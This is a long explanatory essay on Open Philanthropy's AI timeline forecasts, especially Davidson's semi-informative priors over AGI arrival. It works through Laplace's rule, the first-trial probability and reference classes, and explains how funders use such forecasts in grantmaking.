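# Forecasting reports on AI timelines and their use in grantmaking

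## What are AI timeline reports, and why would a grantmaker want them?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated AI milestone arrives, such as a 10% chance by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. An AI timeline report is a long written argument for such a distribution. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, wrote several between 2020 and 2023 because the value of a grant can depend on when advanced AI arrives. Grants made in the same year can take very different lengths of time to produce results. A grant to a group that studies today's AI systems may produce results in two or three years, while a scholarship for a school pupil who might later work on AI policy may take twenty. If advanced AI arrives in ten years, the scholarship comes too late to affect it, but if it arrives in sixty, the research may concern systems that nobody uses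 any more.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which decisions depend on the forecasts. She said the most important question was whether anyone could make a good case for a probability in the tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within the next 10 to 20 years. If so, the funder would move money to AI from other threats to humanity's survival, and to such threats in general from its other causes. It could also fund more specific work, because it would have a fair chance of knowing which institutions would build the technology and what kind of model they would train.

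If the plausible dates had been 40 to 80 years away, Cotra would have favoured slower investments, such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and broad education in careful reasoning. The funder would then have had more reason to talk to people whose children might become researchers decades later than to the machine-learning researchers of 2021.

### The funder and its reasons

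Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had been funding work on AI safety since 2015, well before it produced any timeline reports. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), the new name reflects the organisation's shift from mostly serving Good Ventures to advising many donors. Its mission and its way of choosing causes stayed the same. The timeline reports were all published under the old name, and the copy of Davidson's *Semi-Informative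 Priors Over AI Timelines* on the new website has an editor's note saying that some of its content may be outdated.

Coefficient Giving compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how much philanthropic money they already attract) and their tractability (how much additional money could achieve). In some causes its staff can then measure results, for example by testing whether a campaign against lead in paint has reduced the lead in people's blood. Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of a catastrophe in the same way, so for such goals Coefficient Giving relies on qualitative comparison and on ranking grants against each other. A timeline forecast is therefore one consideration among several, and the grantmaker has no formula for turning a percentage into a budget.

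Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) to inform the funder's technical research and policy work on the risks of advanced AI. A few months later, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he added that even a rough working timeline helps the organisation choose between AI and its other cause areas. As he explained for general readers in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the case for spending on AI now is stronger the larger its effect on society and the sooner people feel it.

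Open Philanthropy had committed to a view on timing before anyone there wrote a full report. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, gave a probability of at least 10% that "transformative" AI would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He called this estimate moderately robust, and said he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% or more. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that without this view he would probably still have made AI a focus area, but a lower priority. He conceded that the view rested on many undocumented conversations, many of them with friends who worked in the field, and that he could not hope to convince sceptics with it. Cotra gave Filan a second reason to put the case in writing, which was that a funder that merely suspects a near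 date cannot persuade the people it wants to recruit to work on the problem.

### Two milestones with different dates

A timeline means little unless its author defines the milestone being forecast. Davidson's milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task, at no greater cost than a person. Either a single program or a collection of narrower programs that together cover those tasks would meet the definition.

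Karnofsky and Cotra instead forecast transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world, whatever abilities produce that effect. Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra defined it more exactly, as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

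In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it requires, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

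Transformative AI could arrive before AGI, as an example adapted from Karnofsky shows. AI systems might read the scientific literature, form new hypotheses and design experiments to test them so well that technology advances as abruptly as it did in the Industrial Revolution. If the same systems could not run a classroom discussion or negotiate a contract as well as a capable person, they would be transformative AI but not AGI, which may take another ten years. Under Cotra's growth-based definition, AGI could also come first, since the economy might need years to reorganise around it, or might never grow at the rate the definition requires. A probability for one milestone by 2036 therefore cannot be checked directly against a probability for the other.

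### Outside view, inside view and the words that go with them

Davidson's method uses a few terms from probability theory, and an everyday example can explain most of them. A couple hires a builder to renovate their kitchen and wants to know the chance that he will finish within ten weeks. They ask ten neighbours how long their own renovations took. Three took six weeks or less, four took seven to ten weeks, and three took longer.

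The ten kitchens form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Seven of the ten were finished within ten weeks, so before the work starts the couple can reasonably put the chance of finishing by then at 70%. This is their prior, the probability they hold before they see a given piece of evidence. Six weeks later the builder is still at work, so the three kitchens that were finished faster no longer apply. Four of the seven slower ones were finished by week ten, so the chance falls to four in seven, or 57%. This is their posterior, the probability after the evidence.

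So far the couple has taken the outside view by counting comparable cases, without looking at their own kitchen. They could take the inside view by checking whether the cabinets have arrived, which jobs remain and how long each will take. This would give them more detailed information, but they would have to judge it for themselves, and a confident builder could mislead them.

The outside view has its own weakness, which is that the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose the couple is also moving the plumbing, as five of the ten neighbours did. One of those five finished within six weeks, one between weeks seven and ten, and three later. Using only these five lowers the prior from 70% to 40%, and the posterior after six weeks from 57% to 25%. This change of about 30 percentage points is twice the effect of waiting six weeks, which was about 15. The problem is worse for AI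 forecasters because nobody can be sure which past inventions AGI resembles, and Davidson describes the choice of reference classes as highly subjective.

### The main reports

Open Philanthropy published a guide to its staff's writings on AI in October 2024. Four of the works that it lists under timelines make up the main series:

1. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using quantities from biology such as the computing power of the human brain, and then asked when somebody could afford that much.
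2. Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, of March 2021, left the technical achievements of AI aside and drew its forecast from comparable past technologies and from the effort that researchers had already put in.
3. His report on explosive growth, of June 2021, examined whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, and whether economics gives any strong reason to dismiss forecasts like Cotra's. He found it plausible that AI could, and no such reason.
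4. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, modelled how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. His estimate, in the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, was about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

The series does not give grantmakers a single house forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her modelling had given roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Her probability for 2100 was about 80%, while Davidson's central figure for human-level AI by that year was about 20%. Davidson noted that the definitions behind the two numbers differ slightly, but that can hardly explain a factor of four. Most of the gap must come from the methods and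 from the evidence that each author allowed in. Both worked for Open Philanthropy, which never chose between their forecasts. It states that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree, and Cotra labelled her report a work in progress.

### Isolated since 1956

Davidson's March 2021 report is the one that relies most purely on the outside view. An inside-view forecast of AGI requires a judgment about which steps remain, or what share of the way researchers have already come, and experts disagree about both. Davidson wanted to know what a person could reasonably believe before taking a position on such questions. In his thought experiment, someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the start of the field of AI. Each year this person learns only the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researcher-years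 worked and the amount of computation used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by some later year.

The isolated forecaster has never heard of a chess program or a language model, and doesn't know what AI researchers think of their own prospects. The forecaster has only common sense, a knowledge of how long other ambitious technologies took, and the record of effort and failure in AI. The couple with the kitchen would have been in the same position if they had spent the six weeks abroad and received only a weekly message with the builder's hours and the news that he had not finished.

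Davidson leaves most of what is known about AI out of his forecast, and defends this by saying that the result is a starting point. He calls it a prior because readers can adjust it for whatever they believe about recent progress, and two people who disagree about that progress might still agree on where to begin. (Strictly speaking, he notes, it is also a posterior, since it already takes account of the failure to build AGI up to the end of 2020.) The drawback is that an estimate that excludes the performance of actual AI systems can be far from what a well-informed person ought to believe, and the more it excludes, the further off it may be.

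Davidson chose 2036 as his main date so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's from 2016. His central estimate is a probability of about 8% that somebody develops AGI by the end of that year. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. He presents these numbers as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and expects others using the same method to arrive at different ones.

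The central figure is a little below Karnofsky's 10%, but it is for a milestone that is harder to reach in most respects, and it leaves out everything AI researchers had achieved by 2021. The range is harder for a funder to use, because it runs from no higher than the 1% that Karnofsky had treated as a floor to well above the probability he had used to justify prioritizing AI.

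## How does a semi-informative prior turn years without AGI into a probability?

Unlike the couple with the kitchen, who had ten neighbours to compare with, the forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 has no finished AGI projects to count and knows only that a run of years has passed without success. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, turns such a run into a probability. Davidson begins with this rule, finds that it gives AGI far too high a probability, and corrects it by changing its starting assumptions.

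### Laplace's rule and the sunrise

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives a probability of 100% after only three days, which is far too confident. For AGI, the same division gives too low a probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, explains that zero successes divided by any number of years is zero, so AGI would never have any chance of arriving.

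Laplace supposed instead that the sun has the same chance p of rising every day, and that the observer doesn't know p. At first every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, so the observer's average estimate is 1/2. Each sunrise shifts belief towards the higher values, because a sunrise is more likely if p is high. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the weight on each value by p after each sunrise. After n sunrises the weight on each value is proportional to pⁿ, and the weighted average of p is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That average is 4/5 after three sunrises and 1001/1002 after a thousand.

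Another way to read the formula is to imagine that, before the count began, the observer had already seen one day with a sunrise and one without. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then the share of all days, real and imagined, on which the sun rose. Davidson calls the imagined days virtual observations.

For AGI, each trial is a calendar year and a success is building AGI. Davidson counts 64 failed years from 1956 to the end of 2020. Adding the two virtual observations gives one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%.

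The chance by 2036 comes from multiplying together the chances that each of the next 16 years fails. For 2021 that chance is 65/66. If 2021 does fail, the chance for 2022 is 66/67, and so on up to 80/81 for 2036. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81. The chance that somebody succeeds in at least one of those years is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. (The last factor in Davidson's printed version is 81/82, which is one year too many, but the rounded answer is the same.)

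The yearly estimate falls with each failure even though p never changes. Epoch AI distinguishes between p, which describes how hard the problem is, and the estimate, which reflects the forecaster's belief about p.

### Why 20% is too high

A starting estimate of 1/2 has little effect on the forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow, because the sun has already risen on so many days. But with the same starting estimate, the people at the Dartmouth conference should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year. The chance of ten failed years in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so they should have been 91% confident of AGI within a decade. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have rejected both numbers as too high.

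The 64 failures since then have lowered the estimate a lot, but they haven't removed the error. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. A sensible forecaster would have been doubtful in 1956 and more doubtful after every failure. Davidson compares using the rule to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for about another month, even though most buildings last much longer.

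Other priors meant to express ignorance do no better here. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and an 82% chance within the first ten.

The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial lasts, which ought to make no difference. If a trial is two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of AGI within it is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If a trial is a month, there are 120 trials and the chance is 1 − 1/121, or 99%. Laplace's rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance, so a shorter trial means a 50% chance of AGI within a shorter time. A starting point that changes so much with the unit of time is hard to trust, although the forecast for 2036 barely moves, because by 2020 the real failures far outnumber the two virtual observations. Two-year trials give 8/41 and monthly trials give 192/961, both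 still about 20%.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of updating and lets the forecaster choose four things that the simple calculation had fixed:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson's central value for a calendar year is 1/300, which he bases on comparisons with other ambitious research.
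- The number of virtual successes sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's value is 1, and Davidson mostly keeps it.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. Earlier failures say little about the chance of success afterwards. His usual date is 1956.
- The trial definition is the unit of effort. It is a calendar year here, though Davidson also uses researcher-years and computing power.

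(Readers who come to the method through Epoch AI's guide should know that it gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip. His value is 1/300, and 4% is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

The inputs are based on the beta distribution, a family of curves that describe belief about an unknown probability p. The number of virtual successes, v, and the number of virtual failures, b, determine the shape of each curve. The weight on each value of p is proportional to p^(v−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the average of p is v/(v + b), the share of virtual observations that are successes. Setting v and b both to 1 gives Laplace's flat curve.

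These curves are convenient because updating them is only a matter of counting. A failed trial multiplies the weight on each value of p by (1 − p), which has the same effect as adding 1 to b. After n failures the average is therefore v/(v + b + n). If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then v + b equals N × v, and the chance of success on the next trial becomes

1/(N + n/v).

The estimate starts at 1/N, and each failure adds 1/v to the denominator, where v is the number of virtual successes and need not be a whole number. Each failure adds 2 if v is 0.5, 1 if v is 1, and 0.1 if v is 10.

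### The calculation with calendar years

With one virtual success the chance over several years has a simple formula. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after it with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Over m trials everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1) as the chance that all of them fail. The chance of at least one success is

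m/(N + n + m − 1).

In Davidson's central case, N is 300, n is 64 and m is 16, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 16/179, or 8.9%, and 1/1000 gives 16/1079, or 1.5%. These are Davidson's own results for calendar years. The other columns in the table below use the same formulas with different numbers.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years | Chance for 2021 alone | Chance from 2021 to 2036 | Chance from 2027 to 2036, if nobody has built AGI by then |
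|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/66 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1/164 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1/364 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The formula also shows how Davidson removes the dependence on the length of a trial. There are N − 1 virtual failures, so the chance of success is the number of new trials divided by the sum of virtual failures, real failures and new trials. In the central case, that is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16). To count in months instead of years, one can multiply all of these numbers by twelve without changing the fraction. Laplace's rule always uses one virtual failure, whether a trial lasts one month or two years, so its result depends on the length chosen.

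The last column updates the forecast to the end of 2026, assuming that nobody has built AGI by then. Davidson did not publish this calculation. With 70 failures and ten years left, the central case gives 10/379, or 2.6%. Most of the drop from 4.2% comes from the shorter period. The six extra failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370, or from about 0.275% to 0.270%. Over a full 16 years, to the end of 2042, the chance would be 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2%.

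The same is true of the whole record since 1956. Sixty-four years of failure reduce a starting yearly chance of 1/300 by less than a fifth, and one of 1/1000 by only 6%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. A forecaster who puts the chance by 2036 at around 1% must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures reduce high starting estimates much more. With calendar years, one virtual success and a 1956 start, the chance by 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high the first-trial probability is.

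### How much do the virtual successes and the start date matter?

The number of virtual successes reflects how sure the forecaster is about the difficulty of AGI. A low number suits someone who thinks AGI is either quite easy or extremely hard, because a few decades of failure would rule out the easy case and should sharply lower the estimated probability of AGI. Someone with many close precedents would choose a high number and lower the estimate only slightly after the same failures.

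Epoch AI shows that if the estimated yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/100, a hundred years of failure lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. With a tenth of a virtual success, it would fall to 1/1100. Davidson finds both ten and a tenth unreasonable. If the yearly chance were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of about 37%, which is surprising enough to justify lowering the estimate further than 1/110. Fifty years of failure would be less surprising, but with a tenth of a virtual success they would already cut the estimate to 1/600. He prefers values between a half and one. In the central case, the choice within that range makes little difference: the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success and 4.2% with one.

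The start date can matter more, but only if it is very early. The central figure rises to 4.8% if the count starts in 2000, when by one estimate computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and falls to 2.3% if it starts in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since society began. That would add almost seven thousand failures and reduce the chance to about 0.2%.

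Davidson rejects that last figure because a year in the Bronze Age brought less technical progress than a year in the twentieth century. He gives ancient years less weight, using world population, world economic growth, or the growth of French income per person as a rough measure of progress. On these measures, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the central figure falls to about 3%.

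An early start date has the same effect as a low first-trial probability. With one virtual success, someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC and sees 139 failures before 1956 has the same beliefs as someone who starts with 1/239 in 1956. People who disagree about when the search for AGI began can therefore reach the same forecast if they agree on how likely success was in 1956.

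### Is AI research a series of equal trials?

AI research doesn't look like a series of Bernoulli trials, which are independent attempts that all have the same chance of success. Each year's work builds on the work before it, and an invention that depends on several earlier ones has almost no chance of being made until they exist.

Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb, however many of them had tried. By the time Thomas Edison's laboratory was testing one plant fibre after another as a filament, each fibre was a little like a lottery ticket. A constant chance of success might describe those months of testing quite well and still be wrong about the centuries before them. For AI, assuming a constant chance has the odd result that the most likely year for AGI, as judged in 1956, is the first one.

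This also makes it hard to define a "first trial". If AGI had practically no chance of being developed in the first year of research, then 1/300 is far too high for that year, and it is unclear why such a number should determine the forecast for 2036.

Davidson mostly chooses the first-trial probability by asking how likely success should have seemed over fifty or a hundred years, then working backwards. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success within a hundred years, or a 50% chance within 299. A reader who finds the idea of a first trial meaningless can judge those longer-term figures instead. However, the model still assumes that the yearly chance of success is highest at the start.

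One simple remedy is to start counting later. Someone who thinks the field had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years can start in 1966, which raises the central figure only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Davidson admits this is crude, since the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in a single year.

### Dropping the trials

Davidson's main reply, in Appendix 12 of his report, is that the forecast doesn't need the trials at all. Taken together, the inputs give every year after 1956 its own probability of being the year in which AGI arrives. With one virtual success and b virtual failures, the probability for year n is

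b/((b + n − 1) × (b + n)).

The arrival year of AGI follows a beta-geometric distribution. In the central case, the probability that AGI first arrives in a given year starts at 1/300 and falls slowly to about a quarter of that by year 299. There is an 11% chance that AGI takes more than 2,500 years. A forecaster can adopt this distribution directly as a forecast of how long AGI might take, without believing that research is a series of random trials, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is the same either way.

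Davidson concedes that without the trials he has no particular reason to choose this family of curves. He therefore has to show that other reasonable curves would give similar answers, and he expects the answers to differ by less than a factor of two.

His best evidence comes from models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Suppose there are two, and they are independent. For the chance of AGI within a hundred years to stay at 25%, each achievement needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance of completing both in the first year is then only 1 in 10,000, which is much more believable than 1 in 300. The chance that both are complete is (64/163)², or 15.4%, by the end of 2020 and (80/179)², or 20.0%, by the end of 2036. Given that AGI did not exist at the end of 2020, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is (20.0% − 15.4%) / 84.6%, or 5.4%, compared with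 4.2% in the simple model. With a hundred separate achievements, it is 6.9%.

He also simulated a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer than in the simple model and then climbs higher. With ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's yearly chance after about fifty years, and the two then stay within about a factor of two of each other.

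The models agree because the isolated forecaster knows only that AGI is unfinished, so for all they know a single step remains. Knowing that several steps remain would lower the forecast a great deal. In one of Davidson's examples, which uses Laplace's starting value of 1/2, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% with one unsolved problem to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The agreement also depends on holding the hundred-year chance fixed. Someone who thinks a long sequence of steps makes AGI unlikely within a century has to lower that chance, which also lowers the forecast for 2036.

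One of the checks in Appendix 12 is weaker than it appears. Davidson compares his curve with a flat one, in which every year from 1956 to 2036 has the same probability as the first. He reports 5.3% for the flat curve when the first-trial probability is 1/300, and 16% when it is 1/100. These figures are 16/300 and 16/100, the probabilities as judged in 1956, but the figures he compares them with are updated on the 64 years of failure. Updating the flat curve in the same way gives 16/236, or 6.8%, and 16/36, or 44%. The first is still within a factor of two of his 4.2%, but the second is about five times his 8.9%. Davidson has another reason to reject that second curve. It implies that in 1956 the chance of AGI by 2036 was 80%, and an isolated forecaster would have no grounds for such confidence. His conclusion then rests on a separate judgment about which curves are reasonable.

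Davidson calls the argument inconclusive. He says he tried only a few kinds of sequential model, and he lists other distributions he had no time to explore. Even if he is right, the central figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The choice of first-trial probability matters more, since raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 makes AGI by 2036 six times as likely.

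## Where does the first-trial probability come from?

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, but there is little evidence for its value. Davidson favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and says a value below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. The chance of AGI by 2036 is more than twenty times higher at 1/50 than at 1/3000, assuming one virtual success and failures counted from 1956.

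| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years, as judged in 1956 | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.52% |

Past failures reduce a high first-trial probability more than a low one. Doubling the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/50 therefore makes the chance by 2036 only about a third higher, while tripling it from 1/3000 to 1/1000 almost triples that chance.

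### Turning a reference class into a number

In Davidson's procedure, the forecaster lists several reference classes for AGI, each of which highlights a different feature of the project. The forecaster then uses data and intuition to work out which first-trial probabilities would fit each class, and weights the results by how relevant each class seems.

The second step is simple arithmetic. In an example with made-up figures, he supposes that researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. A first-trial probability of 1/61 gives a 25% chance of success over 20 trials, so this class would suggest about 1/60.

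His actual forecast uses four classes. He chose them because he could get a meaningful number out of each, and doesn't claim they are the most relevant. He put most of his work into the framework rather than into gathering data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The considerations behind the classes include reasons for both higher and lower probabilities. Open Philanthropy points out in its summary of the work that a well-funded field is explicitly trying to build AGI and that scientific research has produced many impressive technologies. It adds that AGI would be hugely transformative, and that developments with such large effects are very rare.

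### Eleven successes and no failures

Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. His supplement on this class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists achievements with a start and an end date. Physicists took 75 years to go from not knowing that electrons existed in 1895 to the standard model of particle physics in 1970. The atom bomb came 15 years after 1930, when nobody knew of the strong nuclear force. Steam engines took 148 years to go from the first commercial model in 1712 to supplying 80% of power in the United States. Two of the eleven intervals, of 30 and 93 years, appear to come from research on DNA. The median interval is 75 years and the mean is 78.

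With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years. A typical time of 78 years therefore suggests a value between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate, for readers who think AGI resembles the faster examples.

He gives four reasons for a more conservative estimate:

- AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list.
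- It may arrive as thousands of narrow systems, and researchers may need more than a century to cover every human task with them.
- Fields that explore freely may succeed more often than fields that set themselves a goal in advance. (Nobody in 1895 was aiming at the standard model, which describes forces that were still unknown.)
- The list contains only successes.

He divides the first-trial probability by three for the last reason alone. That takes 1/100 down to 1/300, the value he settles on, so the other three reasons can have had little effect unless he started closer to 1/50. He then works out that 1/300 implies a 25% chance within a century, which he says feels roughly right.

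The lower limit comes from the same class. Given what other fields have achieved, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of AGI below 3% within a century of sustained effort, or below 1% within 30 years. Both figures correspond to a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. He adds that the true limit is probably above 1/1000.

A list of successes cannot show how often such efforts succeed, but we can calculate how many missing cases each estimate would require. Nine of the eleven intervals are shorter than a century. If only 25% of comparable efforts succeed within a century, those nine came from 36 attempts, and the list leaves out about 25 that failed or took longer. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 would require almost 90 missing cases, and 1/3000 nearly 270. Davidson did not make this calculation, and says that ideally he would have gathered data on the success rate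 of ambitious fields. Twenty-five missing cases seems plausible. It would be harder to find 270 serious research fields that had aimed at something comparable and not achieved it within a century, which gives his lower limit some support.

Davidson has two replies to the objection about selection. The first is that a trial is a year of sustained effort by a serious field, and a hopeless field would soon lose its researchers, so a long run of trials is a sign of promise. The second is that most experts consider AGI feasible. He supports this with recent surveys of AI researchers, which fits poorly with his thought experiment, because someone isolated since 1956 would never have seen them.

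The end dates also involve some choice. For steam engines, solar panels, electrification and the internet, the interval runs from an early working technology to widespread use. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value, so it can arrive long before a version that people want to buy. Davidson's definition of AGI requires it to cost no more than a human worker, which puts it somewhere between a first demonstration and mass adoption. Without the four adoption cases, the mean falls from 78 years to 61 and the median from 75 to 69. Both still imply a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50, so the end dates matter much less than the missing failures.

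### Two upper limits and a set of conjectures

A method that gave every ambitious technology a good chance of arriving soon would predict too many inventions. Davidson guards against this with his second class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. He assumes that researchers were working on ten transformative technologies and that the expected number to arrive within ten years is below 0.5, which leads him to an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If the expected number is below 0.25, the limit is 1/300.

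These limits roughly fit his formula. If ten technologies had each been under development for as long as AI and had started at 1/100, an average of 0.58 would succeed in the next decade. If they had started at 1/300, the average would be 0.27.

The limit depends on the assumed count of ten technologies. With twenty and the same half a success, it would be 1/300. In a comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader proposes some candidates for the class: medical advances that extend life faster than people age, mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Davidson considers this class highly relevant in principle, since nobody should trust a method that makes absurd predictions elsewhere. However, he has very little confidence in the precise numbers and rates the class as weakly informative.

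His third class, which he rates as somewhat informative, consists of developments that transformed work and society. He assumes there have been two. Davidson makes the chance in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, which concentrates it in modern times, and arrives at a yearly chance of 1 in 130. Spreading the two events evenly over ten thousand years would give 1 in 5,000. AGI is only one of the transformative developments that might occur, so its chance must be lower than 1 in 130.

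This calculation responds to the objection that AGI's effects would be too large to be realistic. That objection may well justify a limit of 1/130, but Davidson's central value of 1/300 is already below it. The limit is fragile because he has so few cases and concedes that perhaps none of them had an impact comparable to AGI's. If the rate is proportional to the number of events, counting one instead of two would lower the limit to about 1/260, and the highest chance of AGI by 2036 that the class allows would fall from 7.7% to 4.7%. Counting three would raise the limit to about 1/87 and the highest chance to 9.6%.

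The fourth class has the best data and, in Davidson's view, the least relevance. AI Impacts studied how long notable mathematical conjectures remain open, using a sample not chosen for difficulty, and found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. Using 1/170 as the first-trial probability for AGI would give a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036. But a proof can come from one mathematician with one good idea, and Davidson doubts that building AGI is similar.

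Davidson combines the four classes by judgment and says that if he had to pick a number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". His optimistic 1/50 exceeds the upper limits from both the second and the third class. Only the first class supplies a lower limit, so the case against a negligible probability of AGI rests on the eleven successes. The central value is also the conservative estimate from that class, and the other three classes add little beyond being consistent with it. If the trials are calendar years, even 1/100, the top of Davidson's preferred range, gives only 8.9%, which matters to a funder deciding whether to act on Karnofsky's 10%.

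### Inputs chosen to fit the answer

Davidson says he sometimes worked backwards, using his sense of a reasonable probability of AGI by some year to constrain the inputs. He tried to reach a "reflective equilibrium" between the two, a philosophical term for adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree.

The practice exposes bad inputs, such as Laplace's starting value of 1/2, but it also means the forecast no longer gives independent support to the beliefs that shaped it. Davidson's judgment that 25% "feels roughly right" for the first century covers 1956 to 2055, a period that already includes 2036. The formula spreads that 25% over the years and adjusts for the ones that have passed. A reader who starts with 10% for the same century gets 1.6% by 2036, and one who starts with 50% gets 8.9%.

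Davidson admits that he also defines the classes with vague words such as "ambitious", "serious" and "high impact". He thinks his judgments would probably stay the same if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet. The method therefore cannot distinguish AGI from a somewhat weaker milestone, which should arrive sooner.

Reviewers suggested several other classes:

- ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon;
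- hard business problems;
- technologies with a long gap between the first idea and its realisation, such as computers (from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing) and flight (from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers);
- the spread of automation, with AGI as the point at which machines do 90% of today's jobs;
- the growth of the world economy, with AGI as the point at which output passes some level.

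Davidson was not sure what first-trial probabilities these would give. For flight, the answers could be far apart. The Moon landing is one of the reviewers' ancient ambitions, but it is also on Davidson's own list, as the end of 69 years of progress from 1900. A median of 69 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/70 and an 11% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from the Greeks gives a wait of more than two thousand years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability below 1/2000 and a chance of AGI by 2036 below 0.8%.

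Davidson can reject the longer count because only years of sustained research are trials, and ancient Greece had no sustained research on flight. That is a fair reply for flight, but it requires someone to decide when work on a problem became serious. For AI, this means choosing a start date.

### Why the virtual successes and the start date matter less

Both inputs affect only how much the past failures count, and those failures count for little if the first-trial probability is low. The table shows Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036.

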